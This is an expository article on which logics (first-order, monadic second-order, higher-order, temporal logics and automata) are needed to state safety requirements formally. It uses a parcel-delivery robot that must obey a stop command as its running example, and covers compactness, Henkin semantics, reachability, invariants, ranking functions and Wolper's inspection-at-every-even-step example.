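# Which safety properties need higher-order logic to state formally

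## What it means for a requirement to need higher-order logic

A formal specification is a requirement on a system, written in a logic, which is a language whose sentences have exact truth conditions. Engineers write specifications so that a person or a program can prove that a design meets the requirement or find a case where it does not. Logics differ in what they can express. Propositional logic joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". First-order logic adds the quantifiers "for all" and "there is", ranging over individual objects. Second-order logic also quantifies over sets of those objects, relations among them and functions on them. Higher-order logic extends this to sets of sets, functions of functions and beyond, though people also use "higher-order" loosely for anything above first order. Some requirements on AI systems and other machines cannot be expressed in the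 weaker logics, such as the requirement that a machine can always get back to a safe state, however many steps that takes. Requirements written in the stronger logics are harder to check by computer, so it is useful to know which ones need them.

### A delivery robot and its runs

The example here is a robot that carries parcels around a building and must obey a stop command. A *state* is a snapshot of where the robot is, whether its motor is on and whether the stop command is in force. A *transition* leads from one state to another that can come next, or back to the same state. A state may have several transitions out of it, because a door may or may not open and an operator may or may not give the stop command. The states, the transitions and a choice of starting states make up a *transition system*. A *run*, or trace, is one complete execution, recorded as a sequence of the facts true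 at each step. Runs are infinite by convention, so if the robot switches off for good, its last state repeats forever. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats programs that terminate the same way.

Alpern and Schneider identify a property with a set of runs. A program has the property when every run it can produce belongs to the set. Requirements of this kind are *trace properties*, since an inspector can judge each run separately. (Other requirements compare runs with one another.)

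Among trace properties, "safety" has a technical meaning that matches everyday use badly. A property P is a safety property if every violation shows after finitely many steps and nothing later can repair it. In symbols, with σ for an infinite run, σᵢ for its first i states and β for any infinite continuation:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β (σᵢβ ∉ P)

"The motor is never on while the stop command is in force" is a safety property. *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives a practical test for such properties: when a run violates one, you can point to the place in the run where the violation happens. "After a stop command the robot eventually parks" fails this test because, however long the robot has kept rolling, it may still park. It is a *liveness* property, which means that every finite sequence of states has some continuation that satisfies it. Adding a deadline, such as "parks within ten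 steps", makes it a safety property.

A robot that ignores its stop command forever could violate only a liveness property, though most people would call it unsafe. Conversely, Alpern and Schneider count first-come-first-served as a safety property, even though delivering parcels out of order hurts nobody.

They also proved that every trace property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Let P̄ be the smallest safety property that contains P, and let L contain every run except those in P̄ but outside P. Then P̄ ∩ L is P. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose some finite sequence of states had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then lie in P̄ but outside P, and removing them from P̄ would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, contradicting the definition of P̄. For instance, "the robot sounds its horn until it parks" splits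 into "it is never silent before parking" and "it parks eventually". Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that their definitions are correct, because "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts. They instead justified the definitions by their simplicity in topology, where safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets.

Lamport warns that adding a liveness requirement to transition rules can rule out steps that those rules permit. Suppose the rules allow the robot to enter a stairwell with no way back, but to satisfy a liveness requirement it must visit the charging dock infinitely often. Once the robot enters the stairwell, it can no longer meet that requirement. Entering is therefore ruled out, but a reader could not tell this from the transition rules alone.

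### One requirement at each level

The simplest requirement on the robot is propositional:

Stop → ¬Motor

This formula is true or false in a single state. An engineer who wants it to hold in every state the robot can reach wants an *invariant*, which the lecture notes *Safety and Liveness Properties* define as a propositional condition that holds at every position of every trace. The phrase "every position of every trace" is part of the definition but not of the formula, because propositional logic cannot refer to a second state.

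First-order logic has. Let the individuals be states, and let E(x, y) mean that a transition leads from x to y. Then "one step after a stop command, the motor is off" becomes

∀x ∀y ((Stop(x) ∧ E(x, y)) → ¬Motor(y))

More quantifiers cover two steps, or ten. They do not cover "some number of steps", and that is what an engineer needs in order to require that from any state with the stop command in force, the robot can reach a parked state. Second-order logic manages it with a quantifier over sets of states:

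∀x (Stop(x) → ∀X ((X(x) ∧ ∀y ∀z ((X(y) ∧ E(y, z)) → X(z))) → ∃w (X(w) ∧ Parked(w))))

The formula means that if the stop command is in force in x, then every set of states that contains x, and that no transition leads out of, contains a parked state. The smallest such set consists of exactly the states the robot can reach from x, so the formula is true when one of those is a parked state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Second-order and Higher-order Logic* (2019) uses the same technique to express that a graph is connected. The formula quantifies over sets of individuals but not over relations, so it belongs to *monadic* second-order logic, a fragment that is much easier to work with than full second-order logic.

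Suppose the manufacturer updates the robot's software and promises that the new version keeps every trace property the old version had. This requirement is one level up. If the individuals are states and time steps, a run is a function from steps to states and a trace property is a set of such functions, so "every trace property" is a third-order quantifier. Higher-order logics are also called type theories because they assign each variable a type. *Church's Type Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that these types let one discuss sets and functions without running into the paradoxes of naive set theory.

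The manufacturer's promise does not need third-order logic, because it is equivalent to "every run of the new version is a run of the old version", which quantifies only over functions and is second-order. One of the old version's properties is the set of exactly its runs. If the new version keeps that property, every new run is an old run, so the new version keeps all the other properties too. A requirement can be worded in higher-order terms and still have an equivalent in a weaker logic. To show that a requirement needs the stronger logic, one has to show that no formula of the weaker logic expresses it.

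"Higher-order" also has uses that have little to do with higher-order logic. A second-order desire is a desire about a desire, such as a smoker's wish not to want cigarettes. "The operator believes that the robot believes that the stop command is in force" is a higher-order belief, but a propositional logic with a belief operator can express it without quantifiers by nesting one belief operator inside another. In *Should Your Specification Language Be Typed?*, Lamport and Paulson even allow a first-order language to define operators that take other operators as arguments, because they hold that the logic becomes higher-order only when someone quantifies over the operators.

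### What counts as expressing a requirement

The lecture course *Finite Model Theory* (2025) defines a *vocabulary* as a set of relation and function symbols, each with a fixed number of arguments. The robot's vocabulary might be Stop, Motor, Parked and E. A *structure* supplies a domain of individuals and an interpretation for each symbol, so each possible design of the robot is a structure. Logicians call the structures in which a sentence is true its *models*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the example of a sentence from the law of trusts. The sentence's models are all the combinations of a giver, a holder, a beneficiary and a piece of property that make it true.

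Given a vocabulary and a class C of structures, a sentence φ expresses a requirement over C if φ is true in every structure in C that meets the requirement and false in every other structure in C. A logic can express the requirement over C if it has such a sentence.

Whether a requirement needs higher-order logic depends on both the class of structures C and the vocabulary. Suppose C contains only robots with at most 100 states. Any robot that can reach a parked state can then do so within 99 steps, so a long first-order sentence can cover every case up to 99. Or suppose the vocabulary gains a symbol Reach(x, y), and C contains only structures in which Reach holds exactly when some chain of transitions leads from x to y. The requirement then becomes a short first-order sentence, but the difficult part, defining reachability, is now in the description of C.

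The definition also requires a single sentence rather than an infinite list. Dawar (2008) shows that if lists counted, first-order logic could express every requirement on finite systems. A single first-order sentence can describe a finite structure completely, up to relabelling of its individuals. For every finite design that breaks the requirement, one can therefore write a sentence that rules it out. The resulting list picks out exactly the good designs, but an engineer can do nothing with it. No logic with finite sentences can express every requirement. A finite vocabulary yields only countably many sentences, but there are uncountably many sets of runs, so most trace properties have no formula in any such logic.

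### Compactness and completeness

Proofs that first-order logic cannot express something often rely on two theorems. By Gödel's *completeness* theorem, any sentence that is true in every model of some premises can be proved from those premises, using rules a machine can check. A machine can therefore find a proof by searching long enough, but whether it can also recognise that no proof exists is a separate question, called decidability. The *compactness* theorem follows from completeness: if every finite selection from a list of sentences has a model, the whole list has one. If the list had no model, a contradiction could be proved from it, and since a proof uses only finitely many premises, some finite selection would also have no model.

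Suppose the steps of a run are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and c names the step at which the robot parks. Suppose also that we add the sentences "c is not 0", "c is not 1", "c is not 2" and so on, without end, to any first-order description of the numbering. Every finite selection of these sentences has a model, in which the robot parks later than all the steps the selection mentions. By compactness, the whole list then has a model too, and in that model the robot parks at a "step" that comes after every ordinary step. No first-order description of the numbering can therefore exclude such a model.

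Second-order logic excludes it with the induction axiom:

∀X ((X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → X(y+1))) → ∀y X(y))

Let X be the set of ordinary steps. It contains 0 and the successor of each of its members, so by the axiom it contains every step, leaving no step that c could be. The list now has no model, although each finite selection from it still has one, so compactness fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this axiom and two simple ones about successors characterise the natural numbers up to isomorphism, that is, up to a change of names.

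Completeness fails for a related reason. A finite set of second-order axioms can define addition and multiplication and have only one model, up to isomorphism, so it settles every question of arithmetic. A complete proof system would then let a machine list all the truths of arithmetic, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out. Henkin's *Completeness in the Theory of Types* (1950) states the general result that, for any set of axioms a machine can recognise, some valid formula has no proof.

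All of this assumes the *standard semantics*, in which "every set" means every subset of the domain, a strong assumption when the domain is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one second-order sentence has a model exactly when the continuum hypothesis is true, and the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove that hypothesis. Quine called second-order logic "set theory in sheep's clothing". It is hard to think of a requirement on a stop command that depends on the continuum hypothesis, but the parking formula gets its intended meaning from the same semantics that makes some second-order sentences depend on it.

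### Three ways to make the need disappear

People can often argue that a requirement described as second-order is actually first-order, and they can support this argument in three ways.

One is to change what counts as an individual. If only steps and states are individuals, a run is a function f, and "every run reaches a parked state" opens with the second-order quantifier ∀f. If runs are individuals too, with a relation At(r, t, s) for "run r is in state s at step t", the same requirement is first-order:

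∀r ∃t ∃s (At(r, t, s) ∧ Parked(s))

Higher-order logic can always be rewritten as lower-order logic over a larger domain. For example, third-order logic over the natural numbers is second-order logic over the numbers together with their sets, and first-order logic over a domain that also contains the sets of those sets. The rewriting requires an assumption about the class of structures, because the formula means what the engineer intended only if the individuals labelled "runs" include every run the robot can produce.

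Set theory takes the same idea furthest. Its usual axioms are first-order, and its individuals are sets, which include functions, sets of functions and all higher-level objects. Lamport and Paulson sketch a specification language based on set theory. Functions are ordinary values in this language, so an engineer can write "for every function from steps to states" with a first-order quantifier. They rule out quantifying over operators such as union, which applies to all sets and is therefore too big to be a function, and report that they have never needed to do so. Their paper is avowedly polemical, but the testimony of two experienced practitioners seems fair evidence about what engineers can write down. Conversely, in *Set theory with types* (2025), Paulson describes working with sets inside higher-order logic. He concludes from a series of formalisation experiments that higher-order logic,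 though much weaker than set theory, is strong enough for most mathematics.

Set theory does not remove the unintended models, however. Its axioms are first-order, so compactness applies, and if they have any model, they have one whose "natural numbers" include extra members after all the ordinary ones. In such a model, "the robot parks after finitely many steps" can be true of a robot that never parks. A model can also misrepresent the size of an infinite set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Second-order and Higher-order Logic* construct a countable model of part of set theory with a member that satisfies the definition of "uncountable" within the model. A one-to-one pairing of that set with the natural numbers exists, but the pairing is not a member of the model.

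The last way is to keep the second-order formula and change its semantics. In a *general model*, which Henkin introduced, the set quantifiers range over a collection of subsets supplied with the model, which need not contain every subset. The collection must contain every set that a formula defines, so if it contains a set, it must also contain the complement. This condition is called *comprehension*. Henkin proved both completeness and compactness for these models. Both hold because the logic has become first-order in all but notation. Sets are now a second sort of individual, tied to the first by a membership relation, and the result is *many-sorted* first-order logic. *Henkin semantics for reasoning with natural language* uses this reduction to translate a higher-order logic that linguists favour into first-order logic, so that standard theorem provers can work on it.

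The parking formula can be true in a general model even though the robot cannot park. Consider a structure in which a robot passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on forever without parking, and which also has further states, one of them parked, that no finite chain of transitions connects to s₀. Under the standard semantics the formula is false at s₀, because the set {s₀, s₁, s₂, …} has no transitions leaving it and contains no parked state. But a general model may lack that set, and by compactness some do. Every set in the model's collection that contains s₀ and has no transitions leaving it then also contains a parked state from among the further states, so the formula is true at s₀.

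Adding an axiom also cannot force a general model to include the missing sets. The natural candidate, "for every set X there is a set Y with the same members", is true in every general model because both quantifiers range over the same collection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no other second-order sentence works either.

Proof assistants, the programs in which people write machine-checked proofs, in effect use Henkin's general models. Popescu's *Completing Gordon's Higher-Order Logic* studies the logic behind Isabelle/HOL, HOL4 and HOL Light, whose users typically have standard models in mind. Popescu had to add a rule and an axiom to make the proof system complete for general models. Anything proved in such a system also holds under the standard reading, since standard models are among the general ones, but the system cannot prove everything that is true under that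 reading.

Henkin and full semantics agree on a finite domain, because every subset can be defined by listing its members, and comprehension guarantees that every definable subset exists. For example, "x is a, or x is b, or x is c" defines the set of states a, b and c. The two semantics therefore agree about a robot with exactly forty states, and a first-order sentence can fix the number at forty. But no sentence under Henkin semantics can require only that the number of states be finite, so the two can differ again on a specification meant for robots of every size. They can also differ on a quantifier over runs, because runs are infinite even when the robot has few states.

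## Requirements about reaching a state in any number of steps

Suppose the robot's engineers require that from every state the robot can get into, it can still reach a stopped state. This rules out, for example, a software mode that keeps the motor running and has no exit. The robot can get into a state if some chain of any number of transitions leads there from a starting state, and it can still reach a stopped state if some chain of any number of transitions leads from there to one. Let Start(x) mean that x is a starting state, and Stopped(x) that the robot stands still in x, whether or not the stop command is in force.

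### The proof from compactness

Suppose some first-order formula φ(x, y) over the transition relation E were true exactly when a finite chain of transitions leads from x to y. *Expressiveness and Games* (Worrell, 2024) uses compactness to derive a contradiction. Add names a and b for two states, and for each number n let ψₙ be the sentence "no chain of exactly n transitions leads from a to b". Each ψₙ is first-order; for example, ψ₂ is ¬∃z (E(a, z) ∧ E(z, b)). Now take the infinite list φ(a, b), ψ₀, ψ₁, ψ₂ and so on.

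Every finite selection from the list has a model. If N is the largest number in the selection, a row of N + 2 states with a at one end and b at the other is a model, because the only chain from a to b has N + 1 transitions. By compactness, the whole list has a model too. In that model φ(a, b) is true, so some chain leads from a to b. But if that chain has n transitions, ψₙ is false in the model, which is a contradiction because ψₙ is on the list. So no such formula φ exists.

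This does not yet show that the engineers' requirement is beyond first-order logic, since a whole can be first-order when one of its parts is not. A variant of the argument, which Otto (2026) applies in *Invariance and Expressiveness* to reaching any state of a given kind, does show this. Suppose a first-order sentence χ expressed the requirement. Add "a is a starting state" and, for every n, "no chain of exactly n transitions leads from a to a stopped state". A long enough row of states in which only the last is stopped satisfies χ and any finite selection of the additions. A model of the whole list would contain a starting state from which no stopped state can be reached, which makes χ false.

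### Finite systems

The model that compactness supplies may be infinite, but most robots have finitely many states. The compactness theorem is false over finite structures. For example, any finite set of sentences of the form "there are at least n states" has a finite model, but the set of all such sentences has none. As Worrell points out, the proof therefore leaves open whether some first-order formula defines reachability on finite graphs. Logicians use *Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé games* to show that none does. In these games, two players, Spoiler and Duplicator, compare two structures over k rounds. In each round, Spoiler picks an element of either structure and Duplicator answers with an element of the other. Duplicator wins if the chosen elements stand in the same relations in both structures. Duplicator has a winning strategy exactly when the two structures satisfy the same first-order sentences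 with quantifiers nested at most k deep.

Hanf's locality theorem often makes it unnecessary to play an Ehrenfeucht–Fraïssé game. In the version in Dawar's *Topics in Logic and Complexity*, if the elements of two structures can be paired one-to-one so that the elements in each pair have isomorphic neighbourhoods of radius 3ᵏ, then the two structures satisfy the same first-order sentences of quantifier depth k.

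When k = 2, the distance is 9. One robot has 42 states in a one-way ring, with the starting state and the only stopped state opposite each other. A second robot has two separate one-way rings of 21 states, with the starting state in one and the only stopped state in the other. The first robot can always reach a stopped state, but the second never can. In both robots, the states within nine steps of any state, in either direction, form a stretch of ring that contains at most one of the starting and stopped states. Each kind of stretch occurs equally often in both robots, so no sentence of depth two is true of one and false of the other. The same argument works for deeper sentences if the rings are longer.

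First-order logic cannot express connectedness even when the states are ordered. Dawar takes n elements in order and draws an edge from each to the element two places later, wrapping round at the end. The resulting graph is one cycle if n is odd and two separate cycles if n is even. A first-order test for connectedness would therefore give a first-order test for whether an ordering has even length, and Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé games show that no such test exists.

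### Logics that add what is missing

Monadic second-order logic defines reachability with the same set quantifier as the parking formula:

Reach(x, y) := ∀X ((X(x) ∧ ∀u ∀v ((X(u) ∧ E(u, v)) → X(v))) → X(y))

That is, y belongs to every set that contains x and that no transition leads out of. The engineers' requirement becomes

∀x ∀y ((Start(x) ∧ Reach(x, y)) → ∃z (Reach(y, z) ∧ Stopped(z)))

Expressing reachability does not require quantifying over all sets. *Transitive closure logic* adds one operator, TC, to first-order logic, where TC[E](x, y) means that a finite chain of E-steps leads from x to y. *Least fixed-point logic* allows recursive definitions instead. *Learning Formulas in Finite Variable Logics* (2021) defines y as reachable from x in at least one step if E(x, y), or if E(x, z) for some z from which y is reachable. "Least" means that the definition picks out the smallest relation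 that satisfies this condition. On finite structures with an ordering, least fixed-point logic expresses exactly the properties that a computer can decide in polynomial time.

The *mu-calculus* applies the same idea to transition systems. Its formula μZ (Stopped ∨ ◇Z) denotes the smallest set Z that contains every stopped state and every state with a transition into Z. Computation tree logic, a branching-time logic, packages the common cases. In the formula

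AG EF stopped

the letters A and E mean "on every run from here" and "on some run from here", and G and F mean "at every point" and "at some point". The formula is true at the starting states exactly when the robot meets the requirement.

This property is easy to check on a finite system. A checker marks the stopped states, then works backwards along transitions, marking every state that leads to a marked one. It then searches forwards from the starting states for an unmarked state. Neither search follows any transition more than once, so the time is proportional to the size of the system. A property can be easy to check even when first-order logic can't express it, because the limitation comes from the logic's lack of recursion rather than the property's complexity.

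AG EF stopped is not a trace property. A robot that can either keep rolling or stop at any moment meets the requirement. Deleting its transition to the stopped state makes it fail, yet the modified robot's only run, rolling forever, is also a run of the original. Checking runs one at a time therefore cannot determine whether a robot meets the requirement. According to the newsletter Computer Things, the specification languages Alloy and TLA+ have no native operator for "possibly". A user can test whether a state is reachable by asserting that it never occurs and looking for a counterexample, but this does not work for "always possibly". Lamport's *Proving Possibility Properties* gives a proof method for such properties in TLA, the logic behind TLA+.

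Lamport doubts that these reachability requirements reveal much about a system, since everybody already knows, for example, that a user can press a key. In *Proving Possibility Properties*, he accepts them as sanity checks, because a mathematical model in which pressing a button is impossible would be wrong. That seems right for things the user does. But whether the robot can still stop depends on its design, so a state from which it can never reach a stop is a fault in the robot rather than in the model. The better objection is that the requirement is weak, because the path to a stopped state may depend on a door that nobody opens.

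### Termination and chains of authority

A system *terminates* if it has no endless chain of steps (leaving aside the convention that a halted robot repeats its last state). Compactness defeats first-order logic here too. Add names c₀, c₁, c₂ and so on, with the sentences E(c₀, c₁), E(c₁, c₂) and so on. Any finite selection is true in some system that terminates, but the whole list demands an endless chain. In finite systems termination amounts to the absence of cycles, which by Hanf's theorem is not first-order either. Monadic second-order logic expresses termination as

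∀X (∃x X(x) → ∃x (X(x) ∧ ∀y (E(x, y) → ¬X(y))))

In words, every non-empty set of states contains a state with no transition back into the set. Mathematicians call a relation with no infinite descending chain *well-founded*.

Both difficulties arise when people delegate authority over the robot. Suppose the building's owner authorises a manager, who authorises a scheduling program, which authorises other programs. The owner wants every person or program that commands the robot to have authority derived from the owner through some chain of authorisations. The first-order rule "every commander is the owner or has received authority from a commander" is too weak, because two programs that authorise each other satisfy it even if the owner authorised neither. A rule that forbids all such cycles cannot be stated in first-order logic.

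### Fixed bounds

"The robot can reach a stopped state within ten steps" can be stated in first-order logic. People probably want a deadline like this for a stop command anyway, since a robot that needs a million steps to stop is little better than one that never stops. But a deadline that suits one building may be wrong for a larger one, and no single deadline works for designs of every size.

Bounding the number of steps to the stopped state makes the requirement stricter, but bounding the number of steps in "can get into" makes it laxer, because a check that covers only the first hundred steps of each run misses a trap at step 101.

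### Invariants

To prove that the robot never gets into a bad state, one needs a single set of states that contains the starting states, has no transition leading out and contains no bad state. An engineer who describes such a set by a first-order formula has removed the set quantifier by hand. The formula is an *inductive invariant*. Padon, Losa and colleagues (2017), in *Paxos Made EPR*, define it by checks that a first-order prover can carry out:

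INIT ⇒ INV, INV ∧ TR ⇒ INV′, INV ⇒ P

INIT describes the starting states, TR a single transition, INV′ the invariant after that transition, and P the safety property. These formulas describe what a state contains, such as the robot's position or the messages in a network, so one formula can cover infinitely many states.

Let P be "the robot is not on the stairs". Suppose the stair door opens only while the robot is docked, and the robot can leave the dock only when the door is shut. P alone fails the middle check, because a robot in the hall beside an open door satisfies P and may be on the stairs one step later. No run reaches that state, but the check covers every state that satisfies P. Adding "if the door is open, the robot is docked" gives an invariant that passes. This proves that P holds after any number of steps, although the prover reasons about only one step at a time.

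Padon and colleagues used the method on Paxos, a family of protocols by which unreliable computers agree on a value. Its correctness proof uses majorities, which are sets of computers. They treated these sets as a second sort of individual, as in Henkin's general models, and stated as axioms only the facts the proof needs, such as that any two majorities share a member. They then rewrote the formulas to fit EPR, a decidable fragment of first-order logic that restricts how "for all" and "there is" may alternate. A solver for EPR always either confirms an invariant or returns a finite counterexample. They verified Paxos and five variants, three of which had no earlier machine-checked safety proof.

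The *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) finds that, with Ivy, a verification tool built on this approach, putting an algorithm into EPR is not always straightforward, but checking it afterwards is fully automatic. Somebody must also find the invariant. *Plain and Simple Inductive Invariant Inference for Distributed Protocols in TLA+* (2022) reports that no algorithm can find invariants for infinite-state protocols in general, though several tools succeed on particular ones.

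Reachability can also arise within a single state, for example when memory cells point to other cells. In *Simulating reachability using first-order logic*, Lev-Ami, Immerman and colleagues (2009) add a new relation symbol for "reachable" and constrain it with first-order axioms. Their basic axiom is that v is reachable from u exactly when u = v or u has an edge to something from which v is reachable. This axiom defines reachability correctly on finite structures without cycles. On a cycle, an incorrect relation can also satisfy it, because each cell can count as reaching v merely because the next one does. Proving that a path exists is easy with such axioms. To prove that none exists, they add an induction principle for each first-order formula: if a property holds at the start and every edge preserves it, it holds at everything reachable from the start. This is the second-order definition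 restricted to sets that a first-order formula describes. No list of axioms that a machine can generate is complete for reachability, but theirs were enough for a theorem prover to verify all their examples, including the marking phase of a garbage collector.

### Ranking functions

An invariant can show that an event never happens. The standard way to prove that an event must happen is to assign each state a rank from a well-founded ordering, such as the natural numbers, and show that every step lowers the rank until the event occurs. A first-order prover can check a single step, but first-order logic cannot express that the ordering is well-founded, and often cannot express the rank itself. For example, *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic* (Lotan and Shoham, 2024) proves that a particular machine eventually gets a turn in a ring of machines that pass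 tokens to their right-hand neighbours. The natural rank is the sum of the distances the tokens still have to travel, but first-order logic cannot express sums of unbounded length.

Lotan and Shoham solve this by writing a first-order formula that guarantees the rank has fallen without defining the rank. For the ring, the formula requires that the step shrinks the set of positions ahead of the moving token without enlarging the other tokens' sets. They proved once, outside the prover, that formulas built this way always correspond to a well-founded rank if the ring is finite. They used this method to verify three protocols by Dijkstra that recover from any starting condition.

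*Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026) extends the approach to infinite domains and a much wider range of temporal properties. It adds timers that predict how many steps remain until an event, which reduces each property to a question of termination. The tool verified 17 examples, each in under two and a half minutes, using rankings and invariants written by people. Its proof for Paxos had 238 symbols, compared with 521 using an older method. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of verified consensus protocols, finds far fewer proofs of liveness than of safety, mainly because liveness also depends on assumptions about timeouts, message delivery and fair scheduling.

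The engineers' own requirement needs an invariant and a rank together. Let Inv(x) describe a set that contains the starting states and that no transition leaves, and let y ≺ x mean that y has a lower rank than x, where the rank might be the distance to the nearest place to stop. The remaining check is

∀x ((Inv(x) ∧ ¬Stopped(x)) → ∃y (E(x, y) ∧ y ≺ x))

Each state in Inv that is not stopped needs only one available step that lowers the rank, whereas termination would require every step to lower it. Ranks cannot fall forever, so from any state in Inv some chain of rank-lowering steps ends in a stopped state.

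## Counting and repetition within one run: temporal logic and reward machines

A run is easier to describe than a transition system, because its steps come in order. If the individuals are the steps of one run and the vocabulary includes their order, then "after a stop command the robot eventually parks" is a first-order sentence:

∀x (Stop(x) → ∃y (x ≤ y ∧ Parked(y)))

First-order logic could not express reaching a state in any number of transitions because the vocabulary contained only single transitions. Here the vocabulary includes the order of steps in a run, but first-order logic still cannot keep a repeating count along the run, for example to pick out every second step.

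### Linear temporal logic

Engineers usually leave out the variables and write such requirements in *linear temporal logic* (LTL). It adds two basic operators to propositional logic, and each formula is true or false at a given step of a run:

- X φ ("next") is true at a step if φ is true at the following step.
- φ U ψ ("until") is true at a step if ψ is true then or at some later step, and φ is true at every step before that one.

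F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0, so the requirement above becomes G (Stop → F Parked). An example in Shao (2025), *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, combines both operators. Applied to the robot, it is FG Parked ∧ G ¬Stairs, which means the robot eventually parks for good and never goes onto the stairs.

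Every LTL formula has a first-order equivalent. For instance, φ U ψ is true at step x exactly when

∃y (x ≤ y ∧ ψ(y) ∧ ∀z ((x ≤ z ∧ z < y) → φ(z)))

Kamp proved the much harder converse in 1968. *A Proof of Kamp's theorem* (2014) states it for a temporal logic with Until and Since, the past-looking version of Until. Any first-order formula about one step, built from the order of steps and properties of single steps, has an equivalent in this logic. If we evaluate formulas only at step 0, LTL is enough without Since, so it expresses exactly what first-order logic expresses about a run.

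The theorem also holds for finite runs. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (2026) notes that on these runs, LTL with past operators and first-order logic have the same expressive power as *star-free* expressions. These are regular expressions that can use "not" but lack the star ("repeat any number of times").

First-order logic is a natural standard for a temporal logic's expressive power, but not the only possible one. Vardi and Wolper point out in *Reasoning about Infinite Computations* that propositional logic can define any set of truth assignments to its propositions, so it is complete in an obvious sense for a single moment. There is no such obvious standard of completeness for sequences of truth assignments.

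### Inspection at every even step

Suppose the robot's operators want a human to inspect it at every even step, starting with step 0, whatever happens at odd steps. Let Insp be true at a step when somebody inspects the robot. Two formulas look promising:

Insp ∧ G (Insp → X X Insp)

Insp ∧ G (Insp ↔ X ¬Insp)

Both formulas are too strict. Under the first, an extra inspection at step 1 makes inspections compulsory at steps 3, 5, 7 and so on. The second forbids inspections at odd steps. If the operators wanted strict alternation, the second formula would be correct and LTL would be enough. But the requirement must hold "whatever happens at odd steps", so a formula cannot use the inspections themselves to keep count.

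Wolper's *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (1983) proved that temporal logic cannot express some properties that are easy to write as regular expressions. This requirement is the standard example. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) proves a more general version. The *depth* n of a formula is the greatest number of temporal operators nested inside one another. If a block repeats more than n times in a row in a run, adding more repetitions there does not change the formula's truth value.

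For the robot, let wᵢ be the run with i inspected steps, then one step without an inspection, then inspections forever. The missed inspection falls at step i, so w₁₁ meets the requirement and w₁₂ violates it. No formula of depth 10 distinguishes the two runs, and the same argument applies to deeper formulas with larger values of i.

Induction on n proves that a formula of depth n has the same truth value on wᵢ and wⱼ whenever i and j are both greater than n. Formulas without temporal operators agree because both runs start with an inspected step. Joining formulas with "and", "or" or "not" preserves this agreement. For X φ, dropping the first step turns wᵢ into wᵢ₋₁ and wⱼ into wⱼ₋₁, and φ is one level shallower, so the claim for n − 1 applies.

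The remaining case is φ U ψ. Suppose it is true on wᵢ. The claim for n − 1 implies that φ has the same truth value on every run wₖ with k ≥ n, and so does ψ. If ψ becomes true while at least n inspections remain before the gap, then ψ is already true at the start of wⱼ, and so is φ U ψ. Otherwise ψ becomes true later, and φ is true at every step before then. φ is then also true in wⱼ while at least n inspections remain before the gap, and the two runs are identical from there on. So φ U ψ is true on wⱼ too.

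By Kamp's theorem, no first-order formula over the order of the steps expresses the requirement either. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo Theories over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2022) reports the same limit for finite runs.

### Sets of steps and automata

One quantifier over sets of steps is enough:

∃X (X(0) ∧ ∀y (X(y) ↔ ¬X(y+1)) ∧ ∀y (X(y) → Insp(y)))

The set of even steps is the only X that satisfies the first two conditions, and the third condition requires an inspection at every step in X. The formula belongs to monadic second-order logic.

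A finite automaton with two states can check the same requirement. It starts in the state "even". From "even", it moves to "odd" if the step has an inspection; otherwise it has no move and rejects the run. From "odd", it moves back to "even" whatever the step contains.

Büchi, Elgot and Trakhtenbrot proved around 1960 that a set of finite runs is definable in monadic second-order logic if and only if some finite automaton accepts exactly those runs. These sets are called *regular*, and they are also the sets that regular expressions can describe.

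To turn an automaton into a formula, one introduces a set variable for each state, containing the steps at which the automaton is in that state. The formula then requires that every step belong to exactly one of these sets, that consecutive steps follow the automaton's transitions, and that the last step lead to an accepting state. To turn a formula into an automaton, one builds the automaton piece by piece, following the structure of the formula. "And" and "not" correspond to intersecting and complementing sets of runs, and both operations produce regular sets from regular sets. A quantifier ∃X corresponds to an automaton that nondeterministically chooses, at each step, whether the step belongs to X. Büchi extended the theorem to infinite runs, using automata that accept a run if it passes through an accepting state infinitely often.

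### Temporal logics that can count

Researchers have repaired temporal logic by adding fixed points, second-order quantifiers or automata. Wolper, Vardi and Sistla observe in *Reasoning about Infinite Computation Paths* (1983) that a mathematician would probably choose one of the first two, and a computer scientist would probably choose automata.

*Quantified propositional temporal logic* (QPTL) allows quantifiers over propositions. Since a proposition is true at some steps and false at others, quantifying over propositions amounts to quantifying over sets of steps. *Counterfactuals Modulo Temporal Logics* (2023) uses a quantified proposition to track odd and even positions. The inspection requirement becomes

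∃q (q ∧ G (q ↔ X ¬q) ∧ G (q → Insp))

With fixed points, as in the mu-calculus, the property can be written νZ (Insp ∧ X X Z). Here ν denotes the largest set Z of steps such that every step in Z has an inspection and the step two later is also in Z.

Wolper's own extension adds a temporal operator for each right-linear grammar, a kind of grammar that generates exactly the regular languages. He gave it a complete set of axioms and a decision procedure. *Linear dynamic logic* (LDL) puts regular expressions inside the temporal operators instead, so that the requirement is

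[(true ; true)*] Insp

In words, an inspection takes place after every even number of steps. LDL and QPTL can both express every property of a run that monadic second-order logic can. Engineers in industry have needed this expressive power too, and the standard hardware specification language PSL lets them combine regular expressions with LTL.

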